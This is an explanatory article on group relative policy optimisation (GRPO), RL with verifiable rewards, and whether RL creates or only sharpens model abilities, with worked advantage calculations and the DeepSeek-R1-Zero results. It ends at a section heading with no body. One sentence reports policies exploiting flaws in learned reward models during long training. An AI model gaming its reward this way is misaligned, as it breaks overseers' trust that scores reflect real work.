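# Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model what its training data lacks

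## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an algorithm for training large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. It has since become the most common algorithm for training openly released models to reason about mathematics and code, as the newsletter writer cameronrwolfe explains in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

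A language model first learns from text, most of it written by people, so one might expect its abilities to be limited to what that text contains. Reinforcement learning of this kind then trains the model on its own graded attempts. This raises test scores, often by a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model abilities that its training data lacked or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

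### The stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the model seen as a rule for assigning these probabilities.

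The question "What is 17 × 24?", to which the answer is 408, can serve as an example at every stage.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, its parameters (the numbers inside the model) are adjusted slightly to make the tokens that really came next more probable. The training distribution is the mix of text that the model learns from, meaning which kinds of passage occur in it and how often. If the mix contains enough multiplication, 408 becomes a likely continuation of "What is 17 × 24?" But on a worksheet one sum tends to follow another, so a model with only this training may well continue with "What is 18 × 24?" instead of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1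 405B Base, a large pretrained model, supplies George W. Bush's name and then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. For the multiplication, an example might read "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408". Training raises the probability of each token in that reply, given the tokens before it. The model picks up the habit of answering questions, and of showing its working if the examples do. Either people or a stronger model can write the examples. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation.

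Reinforcement learning, the last stage here, needs no example answer. The model gets the question and writes, say, eight complete answers; each answer sampled this way during training is called a rollout. Suppose two rollouts end in 408 and the other six end in wrong numbers such as 398, 418 and 308. A verifier, a program that checks answers, compares each final number with the correct answer, 408, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the two matching rollouts more probable and the other six less probable. The updated model writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats over thousands of questions. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code against tests.

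This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced its reward model with a verification function. A reward model is a second network trained on human preferences to predict which answers people would like better. GRPO is one of several algorithms that use the rewards to update the model. Its distinguishing step is to compare each rollout's reward with the average for all rollouts of the same question, including that rollout.

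Some developers skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. Here, "base model" therefore means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, whatever training came earlier. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematics with models that had only been pretrained, and code and questions about images with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

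The verifier can mark an answer to 17 × 24 only because somebody put 408 in the dataset beforehand. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, identify the answer or test suite attached to each task as the human influence that remains in RLVR. The verifier can also make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model it as noisy, with one error rate for rejecting right answers and another for accepting wrong ones. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "4.08 × 10²". A checker that looks only at the final number will give full marks to a rollout that ends in 408, even if its working is nonsense.

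### Where the answers come from

Supervised training raises the probability of answers that someone supplied. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that the model itself produced and a scorer approved. Most of the argument about new abilities grows out of this difference, and the formulas for the two updates show how narrow it is. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. Supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction

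$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{examples}}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

and reinforcement learning moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{questions},\; y\sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which appears in both formulas, is the change in the parameters that most steeply raises the log-probability of answer $y$. The reinforcement learning formula multiplies this term by the advantage $A$, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. A negative advantage reverses the update and makes the answer less likely. The expectations also differ, because $y$ is sampled from the model in the reinforcement learning formula and from the examples in the other.

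A fine-tuning example can therefore raise the probability of an answer that the model would almost never have written, while a reinforcement learning update acts directly only on answers that appear among the rollouts. If none of the eight rollouts ends in 408, there is no correct answer to reinforce in that round. The probability of 408 might still rise indirectly, since all answers depend on the same parameters and practice on 16 × 23 may carry over, but only experiments can show how far such effects reach. Fine-tuning also has a fixed training distribution, whereas reinforcement learning usually has fixed questions but takes its answers from the current policy, so they shift as the policy changes.

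Fine-tuning, as Lambert describes it, updates the model token by token towards one specific reply, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. RLVR also works on whole responses and shows the model what to avoid. Because it scores each response as a whole, a rollout with one mistake in its third line gets the same reward of 0 as one that was wrong throughout.

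Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that knowing whether a model was trained by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell whether it learned to imitate or to discover. What fine-tuning can teach depends on the source of the example answers, which may be people, a search program, a stronger model or the model's own filtered samples. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and under a strong penalty it mostly redistributes probability among answers that the starting model already gave. This is a conceptual argument from a position paper, but it seems right.

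### Five meanings of "new"

People who say that reinforcement learning taught a model something new may mean any of the following.

1. Greater reliability. The model gets better at something it could already do. Before training it answers 17 × 24 correctly in two attempts out of eight, and afterwards in seven.
2. A new combination of known skills. The model can multiply, and it can write a given number in Roman numerals, but it fails when the question asks for 17 × 24 in Roman numerals. After training it answers CDVIII.
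3. A new procedure, one that the base model never produces in a large number of samples. Asked for 47 × 53, the base model does long multiplication ten thousand times out of ten thousand. The trained model notes that the numbers lie 3 either side of 50 and computes 50² − 3² = 2,491.
4. A fact about the world that the data lack, such as the score of a football match played after the text was collected. Reasoning will not recover it. The information has to come in from somewhere, if only from a verifier that rewards the right guess.
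5. A result that no person had, such as a proof of a conjecture that mathematicians had left open.

We judge reliability, combination and procedure by comparing a model with its earlier version. We judge whether a fact was missing by checking the training data, and whether a result is unprecedented by checking what people already know. Something can easily be new by one of these comparisons and not by another. The trick with 50² − 3² is in school algebra books, so a model that starts to use it has gained something new to the model but already known to people. The same holds for distillation in general. Yue and colleagues report that it can give a model reasoning patterns that its base model lacked, but the stronger model already had those patterns.

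The product of two particular twenty-digit numbers probably appears in no text anywhere, but a model that multiplies reliably can still give it, and nobody would call that a new ability. Even a result new to people might require only greater reliability. Suppose a model writes a valid proof of an open conjecture once in a million attempts. Training that raises the rate to one in a hundred would make the proof practical to obtain, though the base model could in principle have produced it.

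Combinations of skills are hard to classify. Readers will disagree about whether the Roman-numeral answer shows a new skill or two old ones used in sequence. Researchers have tried to clarify this with artificial tasks in which they control the component skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) mentions one such task, the Countdown problem, in which the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a handful of given numbers.

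### What "absent" can mean

The third item in the list speaks of a procedure that the base model "never produces in a large number of samples". The more natural phrase would be "cannot produce", but for a language model that phrase is nearly always false. The reason lies in the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

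$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a finite string of tokens is a product of these chances, so it is also greater than zero, even for kinds of strings that were absent from the training data. For example, a sentence can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the program that prepares the training text normally uses only one of them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models still give some probability to all the others.

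Under a strict reading, no answer is absent from any model and reinforcement learning could never add one, but this reading isn't useful. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a solution 50 tokens long, that would take about 10²⁵⁰ attempts. A model that needs so many attempts doesn't have the ability in any practical sense.

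In practice, "absent" therefore means "too rare to be sampled within a stated budget of attempts". If a single attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably look incapable after 100 attempts, because its chance of at least one success is under 10%, but over 8,192 attempts that chance rises above 99.9%.

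*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of dice puzzles. The base model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It solved none of the puzzles with one or four attempts at each, 32% with 128 attempts, 86% with 4,096 and all of them with 8,192. A version of the same model after long reinforcement learning solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32. Anyone who stopped at four attempts would have reported that training created the ability, but after 8,192 attempts it looks like training made the model much more reliable at puzzles it could already solve.

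How much a model's failure on a question proves depends on how many attempts it gets. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, a model's true success rate on that question could still be as high as about 0.037%, or one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence. More attempts also give the verifier more chances to err. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, it will more likely than not approve at least one of 8,192 bad answers, and the question then counts as solved.

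A report of results needs to state the sampling method as well as the number of attempts, because most experiments alter the raw softmax probabilities before sampling. Yue and colleagues, for instance, used a common setting that keeps, at each step, only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total probability. Under that setting, many strings do have a probability of exactly zero. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice its "accessible support", and they stress that it depends on the base model, the sampling method, the scoring method and the computing budget. They offer no single way to measure it, but they distinguish answers that the model gives readily, answers that are rare but turn up under heavy sampling (the dice puzzles would belong here), and answers behind a barrier, which the model could reach only through a series of improbable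 steps.

### The two positions

Yue and colleagues argue that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only sharpens a model, which means it makes correct answers more likely when the base model already gives them within a practical number of samples. Two 2026 surveys, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* and *Beyond the Black Box*, report the opposing view that reinforcement learning can expand a model's boundary if the tasks are unfamiliar or the training is long enough. On this view, the trained model can solve problems that the base model does not solve even with a large, stated number of samples.

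## How does GRPO work, step by step?

GRPO is a simplified form of an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and keeps most of its parts. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later used PPO to train language models on human feedback.

### PPO's ratio and clipping

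The basic reinforcement learning update assumes that the current policy wrote the answers it learns from. Each update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the model should then write new answers. Writing them is slow, so developers would like to get several updates out of each batch. Schulman and colleagues found that repeating the basic update on the same data often ruined the policy by changing it too much.

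PPO makes repeated updates safer in two ways. It first compares each token's probability now with its probability when the rollout was written:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollout, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before token $t$. The ratio starts at 1. A ratio of 1.5 means the token is now 1.5 times as probable as when the old policy sampled it. PPO multiplies the token's advantage $A_t$ by this ratio to correct for the rollout having come from a slightly different policy.

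PPO then limits how much an update can gain by changing the ratio. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the expression grows until the probability reaches 12% and is flat from there on. If its advantage is negative, the expression stops growing once the probability has fallen to 8%. The minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 5%, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the update still pushes the token back up.

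The token's probability can still go past 12%. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio but doesn't bound the ratio itself. All tokens depend on the same parameters, so an update driven by other tokens can also change this one's probability. Clipping still made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint, though a very low score on one task pulled the second average below zero.

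### The value network and its problems

PPO computes an advantage by comparing the reward with an expected reward. A second network, called the value network or critic, provides the expected reward by predicting the final reward from the question and the answer so far. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the prediction is an estimated chance of success.

Suppose a rollout for 17 × 24 begins "17 × 20 = 340", and the value network puts the chance of success at 0.7. The next line is "17 × 4 = 78", which is wrong, and the estimate drops to 0.1. The second line then has an advantage of −0.6, while the first line takes no blame. In its simplest form the calculation for one token is

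$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the prediction, $s_t$ is the question plus the answer before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward for that token, usually zero until the last one. In practice PPO blends such differences over many tokens to get a steadier estimate.

The value network takes a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. PPO for language models typically uses four networks. Training changes the policy and the value network, while the reward model and the reference model (a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning) only have to run. cameronrwolfe estimates that, at the usual numerical precision, running a model takes about 2 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters and training it takes about 16. A model with 7 billion parameters would need roughly 14 gigabytes to run and 112 to train,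 not counting the extra memory for long answers. Dropping the value network therefore saves far more memory than dropping the reward model or the reference model would.

The value network is also hard to train well. Because only the last token earns a reward, every token in a rollout that ends in 408 has the same target, 1, including the tokens of a line that contributed nothing. The network has to learn from many rollouts which partial answers tend to lead to a correct answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested value networks on mathematics problems and found that they ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. Most steps in a solution hardly change the probability of success, so the network has little to detect.

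Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as a reason to estimate values better. Their method stops a rollout partway, has the model write several continuations from that point, and uses the share that succeed as the value. It beat both PPO and GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks, and it passed the best scores of competing methods in as little as a third of the time. Other researchers have kept the value network and changed how they train it, and *TPPO* (2026) lists several such methods. Dropping the network, as GRPO does, is therefore one of several ways to address the problem.

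### GRPO's objective

Shao, Wang and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs no value network. For each question $x$, the old policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and a scorer gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

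$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group's average estimates how well the current policy does on the question as a whole, which is what a value network would estimate before the first token. It provides no estimates for later tokens and doesn't show which lines of a rollout helped.

Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],$$

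where $L_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$:

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and the groups of rollouts sampled for them. Dividing by $G$ averages over the rollouts in a group, and the factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of one rollout, where $|y_i|$ is the rollout's length. Each token in a long rollout therefore gets less weight than each token in a short one. Some later versions of GRPO changed this weighting.

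The "min" and "clip" terms are the same as in PPO, but GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout gets 17 × 20 right and then gets 17 × 4 wrong, the update makes the correct line less likely along with the wrong one. This partly evens out over many rollouts, because a correct line appears more often in answers that succeed than in answers that fail.

The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the trained policy is from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. Calculating it exactly would mean adding up over every possible answer. GRPO estimates it from the sampled tokens instead:

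$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where both probabilities are for the token $y_{i,t}$, given what came before it. If the reference model gives that token 10% and the trained policy gives it 20%, the estimate is 0.19. If the trained policy gives it 5%, the estimate is 0.31. When the two agree it is zero, and it is never negative.

A simpler estimate, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is 0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second, although the true divergence can't be negative. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) derived the formula GRPO uses by adding a term that is zero on average and cancels much of the simple estimate's noise. He tested both estimates on two bell curves that were very close together. Both were correct on average, but the simple estimate had a standard deviation of 20 times the true divergence,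 compared with 1.4 times for the improved one.

The improved estimate is correct on average only if the tokens come from the policy whose distance it measures, as PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains. GRPO samples its tokens from the old policy, so this condition holds for the first update on a batch but gradually fails over any further updates.

PPO for language models usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, which mixes the penalty into the advantages. Shao and colleagues put the penalty directly into the objective so that the advantages depend only on the rewards.

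### The training loop

The complete algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* runs as follows.

1. Save a frozen copy of the current policy as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of questions.
3. Fix the current policy as the old policy, and have it write $G$ rollouts for each question.
4. Score every rollout.
5. Compute the advantages within each group.
6. Update the policy one or more times on these rollouts, so as to increase $J(\theta)$.
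7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a set number of batches.
8. Retrain the reward model on the policy's recent output mixed with 10% of older data, then go back to step 1.

For step 3, a program only has to store the probabilities that the old policy gave to its own tokens, not another full model. Step 8 retrains a learned reward model as the policy's answers change, which isn't necessary for a verifier that compares numbers.

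Going back to step 1 also replaces the reference model, so the KL penalty restrains how far the policy moves within one round, but the policy can move further from where it began over several rounds. Shao and colleagues tried two rounds and saw most of the improvement in the first.

GRPO can score rollouts in two ways. Under outcome supervision, each rollout gets one reward at the end, and all its tokens share the resulting advantage. Under process supervision, a second kind of reward model scores every step of the reasoning. The algorithm normalises all the step rewards in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later one. Suppose the three steps of a rollout have normalised rewards of +0.9, −1.1 and −0.6. Tokens in the first step get an advantage of −0.8, those in the second −1.7 and those in the third −0.6. The low rewards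 for the later steps make the first step's advantage negative even though its own reward is positive, but its penalty is less than half that of the faulty second step.

Shao and colleagues found that process supervision did better than outcome supervision on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. But process supervision needs a scorer that can judge unfinished answers, and most implementations of GRPO use outcome rewards.

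### A worked group of eight

Take again the eight rollouts for "What is 17 × 24?", of which two end in 408. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. Each correct rollout lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} = 0.433.$$

The two correct rollouts get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. (Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Other numbers of correct answers give these results:

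| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The general formula follows from the same steps. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts is correct, the mean reward is $p$. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared rewards is also $p$, so the variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is its square root. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtains

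$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

GRPO strongly reinforces each rare success on a question that the policy usually fails, and only mildly penalises each failure. If the policy usually gets the question right, GRPO heavily penalises each rare mistake and only mildly reinforces each success.

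A large advantage for one rollout need not mean a large update for the question. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, a proof in *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the average update for a question as

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\mid \text{correct}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\mid \text{wrong}\right]\Big).$$

The bracket points from the policy's typical wrong answer to its typical correct one, and the factor in front scales the step. That factor is largest, at 0.5, when the policy gets half its attempts right. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.1, a fifth of the maximum. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the factor would be $p(1-p)$, which at 1% is about a twenty-fifth of its maximum. The division therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy questions, and some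 later versions of GRPO leave it out.

### When every answer is wrong

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the question in that round. The same happens if all eight are correct.

The KL penalty still acts on such a group. With one update per batch, it adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to the weight on each token. If $\beta$ is 0.04 and a token has become twice as probable as under the reference model, the penalty adds −0.02. This pulls the model back towards the reference model, but the effect is tiny compared with that of an advantage of +1.73.

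All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight is all wrong 92% of the time and a group of 64 is all wrong 53% of the time. At one success in a thousand, even a group of 64 is all wrong 94% of the time. Larger groups help, but each extra rollout takes computing time, and problems that the policy almost never solves contribute almost nothing directly to training.

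This assumes a reward of exactly 0 or 1. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so eight wrong answers will rarely score the same. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answers that score above the group's average. Because it divides by the standard deviation, it can turn small differences in score into advantages of ordinary size. That might help if the reward model gives higher scores to more promising attempts, but it might do harm if the differences are noise.

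### The original run

Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model in the run that introduced GRPO. They started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been pretrained and then fine-tuned on 776,000 supervised examples. Reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The questions came from the fine-tuning data, so the model had already trained on written solutions to them.

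For each question, the policy generated 64 rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens. The batch size was 1,024, which cameronrwolfe interprets as 16 questions with 64 rollouts each. The KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. The policy received only one update per batch, so every ratio $\rho$ was still 1 when the update was computed, and clipping had practically no effect.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
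|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (English) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (English) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The reinforcement learning questions were all in English, but the practice evidently carried over to Chinese problems, which the model had already seen in its fine-tuning data. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether the model gained new ability or became more reliable. Shao and colleagues' own tests with many samples per problem suggested that it became more reliable.

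### One formula for several methods

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning share one form of update, and Shao and colleagues used it to compare several methods. Each method moves the parameters in a direction of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} C(x,y,t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

The methods differ in the data source $\mathcal{D}$, which determines where the answers come from, and in the coefficient $C$, which determines how much an update raises or lowers each token's probability. To put GRPO in this form, we assume one update per batch. Every ratio is then 1, the "min" and "clip" operations drop out, and the gradient of the ratio is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The coefficient then consists of the advantage and a term from the KL penalty.

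| Method | Source of the answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed set of examples | 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model, before this training starts | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Online rejection sampling fine-tuning | The current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| PPO | The current policy | $A_t$, computed with a value network |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups | $A_i + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ |

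Rejection sampling fine-tuning has the model answer each question several times, throws away the wrong answers and fine-tunes on the rest. If two of eight answers are correct, it trains only on those two, while GRPO also makes the six wrong answers less likely. If all eight are correct, rejection sampling still reinforces them, but GRPO does not. If none are correct, neither method has a correct answer to reinforce.

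Shao and colleagues compared GRPO with the two forms of rejection sampling on their model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two forms did about equally well early in training, when the current policy still closely resembled the model it started from. Later the online form did clearly better, which suggests that training on the model's own recent attempts helps. GRPO did better still, which Shao and colleagues credited to its graded and negative coefficients. That explanation is plausible, but GRPO's rewards came from a learned model while rejection sampling used a plain check for correctness, so the difference in scoring may account for some of the gap. The comparison also left out PPO, so it did not test whether removing the value network reduces accuracy.

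## What has GRPO achieved, and how has it been revised?

GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the experiment in a January preprint and appeared in *Nature* later that year. Other researchers soon asked how much of the model's behaviour was new, and several groups found faults in GRPO and proposed fixes.

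### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They gave the model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, without example solutions, and used a short template to instruct it to write its reasoning before its answer.

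Fixed rules determined the reward, which gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy part depended on whether the final answer matched a reference or the code passed its tests, and the format part depended on whether the reasoning and the answer were inside the right tags. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models because they had seen policies exploit these models' flaws in long training runs.

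Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Every 400 steps, the current policy became the new reference model.

The main test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. The revised paper reports that average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

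AIME 2024 took place before the base model's data cutoff in July 2024, so the pretraining text could have included its problems. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-token sequences with test questions or solutions, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter would miss paraphrases. CNMO 2024, a Chinese competition held after the cutoff, is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base, scored 43.2%. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

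Guo and colleagues also made the comparison with PPO that was missing from *DeepSeekMath*. They trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each algorithm. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when $\lambda$, the number that controls how PPO blends value estimates over many tokens, had its usual value of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when $\lambda$ was 1. This suggests that GRPO's main benefits are that it uses fewer computing resources and is easier to tune, and that its final accuracy isn't much higher than PPO's.

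R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made its public model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding supervised fine-tuning before and between two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more readable answers and followed instructions much better, but its AIME score was only slightly higher, at 79.8%.

### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. Nobody had given the model examples of long reasoning, so Guo and colleagues took the growth as evidence that the model had developed better strategies by itself.

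In their best-known example, a partly trained version of the model was solving the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$. After several lines of algebra it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and worked through it again. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Together, ten such words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over the whole run.

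In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the base model already corrected itself in this way. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and searched the answers for self-reflection, using both a keyword list and a second language model as judge. They found a fair number of cases, including an answer about Pascal's triangle in which the model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested behaved similarly.

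The pretraining data are a likely explanation. Guo and colleagues write that the data included many worked examples of reasoning about mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had therefore been trained on many example solutions before reinforcement learning began, although it was given none during that stage.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they contained self-reflection. They sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions and compared those with self-reflection to those without. On nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection might still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, which this test could not detect.

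In their measurements, correct answers averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew roughly eightfold, so if DeepSeek's counts of reflective words are raw totals, those words may not have become more frequent relative to the length of the answers. Reinforcement learning evidently made long, self-correcting answers much more common, but self-correction was not new to the model.

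Liu and colleagues give another reason for caution about large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small pretrained model often used in such experiments, averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with R1-Zero's template and 33.1% with no template. After reinforcement learning it reached about 40% with or without the template. Someone who measured only with the template would report a gain of 32 points, but about 25 of those points merely restored what the model could already do without it.

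The content of pretraining also mattered. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained model weak at mathematics, from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After Liu and colleagues gave the same model further pretraining on mathematical text, including questions joined to their answers, the same reinforcement learning brought it to 20.7%.

### Dr. GRPO and the two divisions

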